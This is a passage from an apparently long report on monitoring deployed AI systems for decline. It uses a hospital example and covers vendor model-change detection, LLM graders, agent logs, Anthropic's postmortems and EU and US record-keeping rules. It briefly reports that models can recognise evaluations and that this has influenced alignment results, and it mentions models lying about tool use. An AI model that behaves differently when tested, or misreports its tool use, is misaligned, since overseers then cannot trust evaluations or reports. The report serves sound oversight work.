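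Chen and colleagues then revised the test to 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 in June, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7 per cent of the numbers composite. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because it no longer followed the prompt's instruction to reason step by step. Most of the fall in accuracy came from this change, since GPT-4's score fell only from 59.6 to 51.0 per cent when the prompt asked for just a yes or no.

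Even the 84 per cent score is weak evidence of mathematical ability. Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A rule that labels those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84 per cent on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 followed such a rule, but the test could not show whether it did. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, which removes the shortcut.

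A company whose software relied on GPT-4's step-by-step answers would have had a problem in June 2023 whether or not the model had lost the underlying ability. The repair would depend on which had been lost, because a new prompt may bring back a lost behaviour but not a lost ability. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor listed three difficulties with such evaluations: sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, doubt about what the test measures, and contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data. The hospital can reduce all three by asking each question in several wordings, balancing questions whose right answer is "yes" with ones whose right answer is "no", and keeping the set private. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, and *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already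 influenced the results of alignment evaluations. A good score on a fixed set that looks like a test is therefore weak evidence about behaviour in production.

### Detecting silent changes in a vendor's model

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled with different dates. Changes are harder for a customer to detect when the vendor keeps the same label. Running a large benchmark every few hours would reveal many of these changes, but it is expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

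Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. These values fluctuate a little from one request to the next, so the researchers average them over a batch of requests and compare two batches:

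S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later batch, and n is the number of tokens. Almost any change to a model's parameters shifts these averages slightly, whatever the subject of the prompt. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for re-running 100 algebra questions. Across all the changes tested, the two methods were about equally good at telling changed models from unchanged ones (AUC 0.92 and 0.88, with overlapping intervals), so the first method's main advantage is its lower price.

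They then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular provider's service for a particular model, every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 concerned models with public parameters, where customers might expect the most stability. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real, although the researchers set a strict threshold of 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average.

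In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a method for detecting model changes from output tokens alone, because only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable. At temperature zero, the model answers such a prompt sometimes with one token and sometimes with the other. A tiny change in the model's parameters breaks the tie, and only one of the two tokens then appears.

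To find these prompts, the researchers send many random ones three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample each of five such prompts 50 times for the baseline and three times at every later check. If nothing has changed and a prompt's two answers are equally likely, its three samples will match a quarter of the time. All five prompts will produce matching samples in one of every 1,024 checks, on average.

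Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts models. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Customers who hadn't read the changelog would not have known they were using a different model. *You've Changed* (2025) also detects changes, but more slowly, by comparing linguistic features of longer texts with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test described in the previous section.

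An alarm from any of these methods means something has changed, for better or worse. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial difference in how a provider converted tokens to text. The hospital could reasonably use such a monitor to trigger a re-run of the full golden set, which would be too expensive to run every hour.

### Grading a sample of real conversations

A golden set covers only the questions its writers thought of. The hospital has to read real conversations to see how the chatbot handles what patients ask. If pharmacists grade a random 400 of the month's 20,000 conversations and find no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent, or 150 conversations a month. Grading more would narrow this range, but pharmacists' time is expensive.

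Many organisations therefore use a second language model as the grader. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to combine this with human annotation, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may not keep up with live monitoring at scale. Before relying on a model grader, the hospital should have people grade some of the same conversations without seeing the model's grades. The rate of agreement summarises that comparison poorly, for the same reason that accuracy was a poor measure of the hospital's alerts. Suppose 2 per cent of answers are unacceptable, and the grader flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the acceptable ones.

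| | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 980 | 1,340 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 18,620 | 18,660 |
| Total | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |

The grader agrees with the pharmacists on 95 per cent of conversations, while one that never flagged anything would agree on 98 per cent. The share of flagged conversations is misleading as well, since it is 6.7 per cent when the true rate of bad answers is 2. If the hospital knows both of the grader's error rates, it can correct for them with the same arithmetic that it used to estimate deteriorations from alerts:

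true rate = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 2%

When bad answers are rare, a small error in the grader's assumed error rate can change the corrected figure a lot. If the grader flags 6 per cent of good answers rather than 5, the same 6.7 per cent implies a true rate of only 0.8 per cent. The pharmacists therefore need to grade many unflagged conversations as well as flagged ones, and two pharmacists should grade some of the same conversations to measure how far they agree.

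The grader can also change, especially if it runs on a vendor's model, so an apparent improvement in the chatbot may come from a more lenient grader. To check for this, the hospital can keep a fixed set of conversations that people have already graded and rerun the grader on it before each month's results.

Privacy limits this channel more than the others. Patients may tell a chatbot things they would not want staff to read. Removing names helps, but Rao and colleagues cite a finding that timestamps and details of activities can be enough to identify someone. If the hospital reads only the conversations of patients who agree, its findings may not apply to other patients, who may ask different questions.

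### Following an agent's steps

Agents are easier to grade in one respect, because their work often leaves a result that someone can check, such as an appointment in a calendar. But an agent may book the right appointment after opening the records of three other patients, so the hospital also has to examine the steps. Participants in the NIST workshops named the cost of lengthy agent tasks as an obstacle, and Rao and colleagues describe how hard it is to assemble complete logs when parts of the system run on different machines.

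Simple counts from the logs can reveal a change in an agent's behaviour without anyone grading every step. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit published by Stella Laurenzo, which covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from reading code before changing it to changing it straight away. Such a shift can show up before anyone knows whether the resulting programs are worse. It can also be harmless, since an agent that finds the right file faster needs to read less. In this case, Anthropic later confirmed that several faults had affected the product, although its account does not support every claim in the audit.

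### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Vendors have records of far more conversations than any customer does, and OpenAI has begun to use them for testing before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how its researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove information that identifies the user, cut each conversation off at a certain point and have the new model write the next reply. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argues that this avoids the unrepresentative prompts of ordinary tests. It should also make the test harder for the model to recognise, since the prompts come from real users.

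The researchers count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, they count again in real traffic and compare the results. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from several models in its GPT-5 series. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at any real usage. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a method based on deliberately difficult prompts.

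The predicted rates serve as a baseline for monitoring. From the first day in production, the vendor can compare each dated prediction with the observed rate, and a large gap means that either the model or its users are behaving in ways the vendor did not expect. The method can miss problems because the old conversations contain what users wrote to the old model, and people may write differently to the new one. OpenAI also used only traffic from users who let their data be used to improve models. Agents are harder to replay because the files and websites they worked on may have changed since.

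Outsiders can try a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI found that estimates based on it were within a factor of about three of production rates on average. Such estimates can distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but they can't show whether a problem's rate has doubled.

### Staged releases and A/B tests

An operator can also limit how many people receive a new version until there is some evidence about it. In a staged release, a small "canary" group gets the new version before everyone else. In an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the two groups over the same period. A flu epidemic that changes what patients ask could distort a comparison of this month with last month, but in an A/B test it affects both groups, so the comparison remains fair.

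Testing a new version on a small group exposes fewer people to possible harm but makes small changes harder to detect. Suppose 10 per cent of the hospital's conversations end with the patient asking for a member of staff. The hospital gives a new version to a random 5 per cent of patients, who have 1,000 conversations in a month. If the new version raises the rate to 12 per cent, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has about a two-in-three chance of detecting the increase. If the rate rises to only 11 per cent, the chance is just over one in four. Dividing patients equally between the two versions would raise the chance of detecting this smaller increase to about three in four, but half of all patients would then use the worse version for a month. A sensible compromise is to start with a small group, which can reveal gross failures, and then enlarge it in steps.

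### User feedback, and what Anthropic's tests missed

Users notice things that no test covers, but few report them. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected pop-up surveys to draw answers only from "people who are unhappy". Suppose patients press the thumbs-down button on 1 per cent of good answers and 10 per cent of bad ones. If 400 of a month's 20,000 answers are bad, the hospital receives 236 complaints. If the number of bad answers doubles to 800, it receives 272. Complaints ordinarily vary by about 15 either way, so the doubling looks like a slightly bad month. Users may also approve of answers that are bad for them, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025.

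Anthropic has twice published a detailed account of a decline that its users noticed before its own tests detected it. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) concerns faults in the infrastructure that runs the Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) concerns changes to products built around the models, chiefly Claude Code.

| Change | In effect | Result |
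|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August 2025; Anthropic began the repair on 4 September | Worse answers |
| A faulty setting on some servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| New code exposed a compiler fault | From late August 2025; Anthropic reversed it on 4 and 12 September | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |
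| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A fault deleted earlier reasoning at every turn | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Poorer programming |

In Alenezi's notation, the first three changes affected the environment e or the code k, and the last three affected the code and the prompts p. According to Anthropic, none of them involved retraining a model, so an organisation that tested only new models would not have tested after any of them.

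The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how traffic was distributed made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong kind of server. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

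Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations, making spot checks, and releasing changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these measures missed the faults. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so benchmark scores did not reflect them. The evaluations were noisy. Each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware, and the reports looked like random variation. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading the affected conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. Staff knew that complaints were increasing, but when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the jump to that day's traffic adjustment.

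Customers would also have struggled to detect the fault. In early August, a customer sending one test prompt an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. Chauvin and colleagues' methods test for lasting changes across many answers and would probably have treated one odd reply as noise.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on its production systems. Its checks still missed the faults of 2026. These were in the products and did not affect the API, so monitoring the API would not have detected them. Many staff were using internal builds that differed from the public one. The fault that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated experiment hid it in most staff test sessions. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated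 test.

The instruction to write less is the clearest case of too narrow a test set. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic reversed the change at once. It now plans to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version.

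The lower reasoning effort was a different kind of failure, because the evaluations had detected its effects: slightly lower intelligence and much faster replies. Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile, but users disagreed. Better measurement would not have settled that disagreement, which was about how much quality to give up for speed.

Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose own tests failed and which chose what to include. They are still unusually informative, as vendors' public notices often contain much less. For example, the first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, lists three affected API services but does not give the cause or size of the decline.

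### Incident reports

An incident report records that a system in use caused harm or nearly did. Public collections include the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Some laws also require companies to report incidents to authorities (see the next section). Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, including harms that appear only after a conversation ends.

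The collections are a poor measure of how common such harms are. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that each database applies its own criteria and the term "AI incident" still lacks a clear definition. A near miss may count in one collection and not in another, so their totals are not comparable. Workshop participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A chatbot's absurd advice to one celebrity may make headlines, but slightly bad advice to thousands of people produces no single event to report. Companies also have little incentive to report their own failures.

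Even a complete and consistent list would lack a denominator. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

A chatbot with fewer reported incidents can have a higher rate of them. Suppose one chatbot has 30 reported incidents in a year over 300 million conversations, and another has 10 over 20 million. The first had 0.1 reports per million conversations and the second had 0.5, five times as many. The public usually does not know how many conversations a chatbot handles, though its vendor does. If reports double from one year to the next, the systems may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or journalists may be paying more attention.

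The hospital knows how often its own chatbot is used, so it can calculate an incident rate from its own log, though it still has to estimate how many incidents go unreported. It can use outside reports to add questions to the golden set. If a chatbot elsewhere told a patient to take a double dose after missing a tablet, that one report is enough reason to add a question about missed tablets, however rare the failure was.

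## Records that let others check a decision, and the rules that require them

After a monitor raises an alarm, someone decides how to respond. People who weren't involved, such as a regulator or the hospital's next manager, may later ask whether that decision was right, and they have only the records to judge it by.

### What "traceable" means

Measurement scientists use the word strictly. JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, defines it as a property of a result that somebody can link back to a reference by a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which adds some uncertainty. NIST uses this definition in its own work and recommends it to others. (Calibration here means comparing an instrument with a better standard. It has nothing to do with predicted probabilities.)

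Take a scale in a hospital pharmacy. The pharmacist checks it with a metal weight, a laboratory has compared that weight with its own standard, and a national institute has compared the laboratory's standard with the unit of mass. Suppose the laboratory's standard is uncertain by 0.05 milligrams, the comparison with the pharmacy's weight adds 0.3 and the scale itself adds 1. If these errors are independent, the total is:

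√(0.05² + 0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.05 milligrams

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the scale, so buying a better reference weight would waste money. The pharmacist can tell this only because somebody recorded the uncertainty at each link.

The hospital's 64 per cent sensitivity also rests on a chain. It depends on a log of alerts, on staff who recorded which patients deteriorated, and on a written definition of deterioration. Errors can enter at each link, and the sampling error calculated in earlier sections covers only one of them. Suppose a new coding rule leads staff to record 1 per cent of the 900 patients who did not deteriorate as if they had. That adds 9 false cases, and about a fifth of those patients had an alert anyway:

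apparent sensitivity = (64 + 0.2 × 9) / (100 + 9) ≈ 60%

The model hasn't changed, but its measured sensitivity has fallen by almost four points. Collecting data from more patients would not remove the error. A dated note of the coding change would at least let a reader suspect the error.

The analogy fails at the end of the chain because AI testing has no shared standard like the kilogram. The hospital chose its own definition of deterioration, and another hospital with equally careful records may have chosen a different one, so their figures may not be comparable. And while a weight has the same mass on any scale, sensitivity depends on both the model and the patients it is tested on.

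The chain also runs in only one direction, from a result back to a reference. Someone checking a decision needs to trace it back to the result and to the version of the system that produced that result. JCGM notes that "traceability" can also mean the history of a document or an item, and recommends the full term "metrological traceability" where the two could be confused. The history sense is closer to what NIST's AI framework seems to call for. The hospital can still follow the metrological practice of stating the uncertainty at every step, and it should heed JCGM's warning that traceability does not guarantee an absence of mistakes.

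### A monthly record

NIST suggests documenting test sets, metrics and tools, along with any metrics the organisation considered but did not use. If a team computed six measures and reported only the one that looked best, a reader would learn this from the list of unused metrics.

Suppose the hospital monitors sensitivity with the CUSUM chart described earlier, using a threshold of h = 3. In the eight months after launch, the alerts caught 65, 62, 66, 63, 60, 58, 56 and 57 of the 100 patients who deteriorated each month. The record for the last of these, month 9, might look like this:

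| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cases | All 1,000 patients scored in month 9; outcomes complete |
| System | Model version 2.1; alert cut-off unchanged since launch |
| Outcome | Hospital's definition of serious deterioration, first edition |
| Data and code | Saved copy of the month's data; analysis script, version 4 |
| Raw outputs | Score, alert and outcome for every patient |
| Result | 57 of 100 deteriorations had an alert; 180 false alerts |
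| Uncertainty | 47 to 67 per cent; baseline of 64 per cent, 55 to 73 |
| Limit | Review if the CUSUM reaches 3 (k = 0.5); signed before launch |
| Status | CUSUM rose from 2.3 to 3.2, so a review is due |
| Reviewer | A statistician outside the team that runs the model |
| Decision | Keep the alerts on; nurses also check patients just below the cut-off; examine the 43 missed cases within two weeks |
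| Reasons | Switching off would lose 57 correct alerts a month |
| Approved by | Named manager, with the date |

The running sum justifies a review, although the month's result alone, whose interval includes the baseline, would not have. A reader can recompute the sum from the eight monthly figures: 2.25 + (64 − 57)/4.8 − 0.5 ≈ 3.2, where 4.8 points is the standard deviation of a monthly result.

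### What one missing entry costs

If the records omit the model version, a reader cannot connect a drop in performance to an update. Suppose the earlier records show that version 2.0 ran until month 5, when the supplier replaced it with 2.1. The alerts caught 320 of 500 deteriorating patients (64 per cent) before the change and 231 of 400 (58 per cent) after it. A reader who knows the versions will suspect the update, and the hospital can test this by running version 2.0 on the saved data from months 6 to 9. If version 2.0 would have caught about 256 of those 400 patients (64 per cent), the update probably caused the drop. If it would have caught about 231, the patients have changed.

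Without the version entries, nobody can tell whether the model or the patients changed, even with more outcome data. The hospital then doesn't know whether going back to the old version would help.

If the hospital kept only monthly totals, it could not later check how the model performed for patients who speak little English. If the records did not show when the limit was set, a critic could say that the manager picked h = 3 after seeing a sum of 3.2. A limit of h = 4 would have been just as defensible and would have raised no alarm.

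A log of the system's behaviour also omits what people do. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and human oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't capture. The hospital needs records of its nurses' actions for a statistical reason too. Nurses who act on alerts change the outcomes, as described earlier, and a monitor can correct for that only if someone recorded which patients received treatment.

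The hospital can save its chatbot's prompts, settings and every answer, but not the model's parameters, which the vendor holds. It can also record the model name and date, and keep the results of regular checks for unannounced changes. These records give others evidence of whether the model changed, but don't let them run the old model again.

### Why somebody else should check

Suppose the model's developers examine the 43 missed cases and conclude that 9 of them were never serious deteriorations. Each correction may be honest, but sensitivity rises to 57 of 91, or 63 per cent, the CUSUM falls back to about 2, and the review is cancelled.

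Their mistake was to check only the cases that counted against the model. If a similar share of the 57 caught cases were also wrong, about 12 would be removed, leaving 45 caught cases out of 79, or 57 per cent again. An outsider with no stake in the result is more likely to ask for the caught cases to be checked too, and the saved patient-level data make that possible.

A good reviewer would also question the baseline. If true sensitivity had been 60 per cent all along and the launch month's higher result was due to chance, this CUSUM would raise an alarm after about eight months on average, which is when it did. The monthly figures are evidence against that explanation, though not conclusive. In the first four months after launch, the alerts caught 256 of 400 patients (64 per cent), and the lower results came later. But the reader chose where to split the series after seeing the results,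 which makes the contrast look stronger than it is.

Reviewers need more than independence. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written with two other US bank regulators, asks for "effective challenge" from people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed. A junior analyst in another department may have the expertise and independence but lack the standing to get the head of lending to change a decision. NIST likewise suggests assessing the "independence and stature" of the people who test.

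### The EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include credit-scoring models and many AI medical devices. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the *deployer*, who uses it (for example, a hospital that buys its model).

Providers must build systems that log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12*, from its online edition of the Act, states that the purpose is to make a system traceable to a degree appropriate to its use. The fuller text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* requires the logs to help people spot risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. Other articles require keeping logs for a period that suits the system's purpose,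 and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the bank in the earlier example, whose loans take two years to show their outcomes.

The Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect, document and analyse performance data "actively and systematically", so they cannot just wait for complaints. But providers can have trouble getting that data, because only the hospital knows which patients deteriorated, and under the article deployers "may" supply such data but do not have to.

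Under the Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A decline in performance therefore matters if it means the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act sets no figure for that level.

*Article 73* gives a provider up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects the evidence but could conflict with an urgent repair, so an operator needs to save the faulty version before changing it. For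 medical devices, the article limits reports to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because device law has its own reporting system. A death after a missed alert would normally be reported through that system.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, including logging and corrective action, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left the general starting date for Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reporting, at 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, concludes that these two duties already apply to AI in some regulated products.

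That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the law. The requirements a provider would monitor against don't apply yet, and neither do the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The Omnibus also exempts most systems that reach the market before the postponed dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a provider can't safely assume that either reading is correct.

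The exemption is poorly suited to the purpose of monitoring, because a model's performance can decline as its patients change even if its design stays the same. Such a model could stay outside the Act for years. A provider might also hesitate to repair it if the repair could count as a significant change.

The original Act required the Commission to lay down a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. Lawmakers made the change so that providers can fit the monitoring system to their own organisation, but regulators may not be able to compare the resulting plans easily. For incidents, the Commission released draft guidance and a reporting form in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025),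 after the Act's 2 August deadline for the guidance.

### US banks, medical devices and federal agencies

The Federal Reserve's guidance SR 26-2, which replaced a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026, comes closest to describing the monitoring cycle in this report. A bank compares predictions with real outcomes and considers adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model if deviations from the bank's own thresholds persist. For a model that has deteriorated, the guidance also mentions overlays, which are corrections that staff apply to the model's output, but it doesn't include withdrawal among these responses.

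The guidance is not enforceable. It states that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's credit model but not its chatbot, which is harder to monitor. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, announces a request for information on banks' use of AI that will cover generative and agentic AI. It also withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

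The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to get authorisation before making a significant change to a medical device. A *predetermined change control plan*, on which the FDA finalised guidance in December 2024, lets the manufacturer get authorisation for planned changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, the tests each one must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. If a retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. As with the hospital's preset limit, the criteria are set before the data arrive, but here a regulator has also reviewed them. The plan is optional, however, and covers only changes the manufacturer wants to make, so it doesn't require anyone to check whether a change is needed.

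In September 2025, the FDA requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. Its questions included what should trigger a closer assessment and how companies respond when performance falls. The agency presented the request as a basis for discussion, not a proposal for new requirements.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, governs federal agencies' own use of AI. It covers "high-impact" uses, where the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, continuing monitoring and human oversight. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must stop it, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. This duty applies when a required practice is missing, not when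 the system performs poorly, so an agency could comply in full while running a mediocre model.

| Rule | What triggers action | What follows | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | Report, investigate, correct | Binding; starting date disputable |
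| SR 26-2 | Results outside the bank's own thresholds | Consider adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment | Not enforceable |
| FDA change plan | Manufacturer wants to make a planned change | Release it if it passes the agreed tests | Optional |
| OMB M-25-21 | High-impact use lacks a required practice | Stop the use, or obtain a waiver | Binding on federal agencies |

No rule in the table sets a limit on how far performance may fall. The FDA's plans come closest, because the agency reviews the manufacturer's pass marks. Under the other rules, the organisation chooses its own limit or works from a general standard.

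Organisations can also adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A comparison by NIST matches the framework's item on monitoring in production with the standard's provisions on measurement and event logs. It also matches the framework's item on independent assessors with the standard's provisions on internal audit. A hospital could probably use one good set of records for both the framework and the standard.

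### The paperwork objection

Sceptics may expect these requirements to produce paperwork without changing how the system runs. The best-known evidence for that view comes from New York City. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Two companies could use the same software but have different duties because they give it different weight. From outside, an employer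 with no tool looks the same as one that is hiding a bad audit. The study uses the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which researchers can't count the employers that fail to comply.

The audits that did appear compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it passes 30 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. A rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above that. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. They had a motive to do so, because fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit with a poor ratio could help a plaintiff win far more.

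Later checks on New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, found little improvement. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the public audits they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits, in 44 reports, covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one potential violation. The state's auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

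The objection is right about this law, but the law lacks most of what makes a record useful. Employers decide whether they are covered, no office collects the reports, and the law itself requires no action, however bad the result. The hospital's record differs especially on the last point, since a sum of 3.2 in month 9 led to a review and a sum of 2.9 would not have. The gap between one violation and 17 also suggests that the city lacked a competent second check, which more forms would not have provided.

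NIST's *GMP 13 Ensuring Traceability* (2019) says that a NIST test number does not prove a laboratory's measurements are sound, although laboratories sometimes cite one as if it did. The hospital can easily check whether its own records are better evidence by giving last month's file to someone outside the team and asking them to recompute the sensitivity, identify the model version, and say what the hospital's rules required it to do. If they can't, theGMP 13 problem applies to the hospital too, because its records don't let others check its decisions.

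Such a test doesn't remove the motive to avoid measuring, which grows with the harm a bad result could do to an organisation. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour, a promise that honest audits won't be used against them. Article 20 of the EU Act could create the same motive, since a provider that never monitors its system has less reason to think anything is wrong. Article 72 counters this by making failure to monitor a breach in itself.

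## Recalibrating and other repairs

The alarm in the hospital's ninth month led to a review and no change to the model, because an alarm shows that performance has changed but not why. After an alarm, staff confirm it, rule out faults in the data, find the cause, choose the smallest change that would correct it, test that change on new patients, and then release it. The order matters because a repair aimed at the wrong cause can hide the fault or add another.

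Suppose that in one month of the hospital's second year, 150 of its 1,000 patients deteriorate, while the model's mean predicted risk is still 10 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the monthly count ordinarily varies by about 9.5 either side of the expected 100, and this one is 50 above it. If the excess were smaller, the hospital could reasonably wait for another month's results before acting.

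### Data faults and other causes

Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, point out that staff can sometimes restore performance by correcting a technical error, such as one that follows a revised data standard. Adjusting the model in such a case would be a mistake. Suppose sicker patients have arrived, as in the winter month described earlier, and the model would predict an average risk of 15 per cent if its inputs were right. A broken laboratory feed makes the patients look healthier, so the model predicts 10 per cent. If the hospital raises every prediction to match the outcomes, the predictions will match the outcomes on average until an engineer repairs the feed. The model will then predict 22 per cent on average, while 15 per cent of patients deteriorate.

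If the data are sound, the team has to look for other causes. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend the fishbone diagram, which hospitals already use to investigate other failures. The fall in performance goes at the head of the fish, and each branch lists one group of possible causes, such as one type of drift. The hospital could write a new admissions policy, a replaced blood-pressure monitor and a new infection on the branches, then compare the date of each with the date of the decline.

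The cause may also lie in how people use the model. Davis and colleagues monitored VSAIL, a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136 because the centre had begun using the model on a much broader population. Among the original kind of patients it was still 22. The more useful question was therefore whether the extra screening was worthwhile, though someone who saw only the overall figure might have blamed the model.

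### The arithmetic of recalibration

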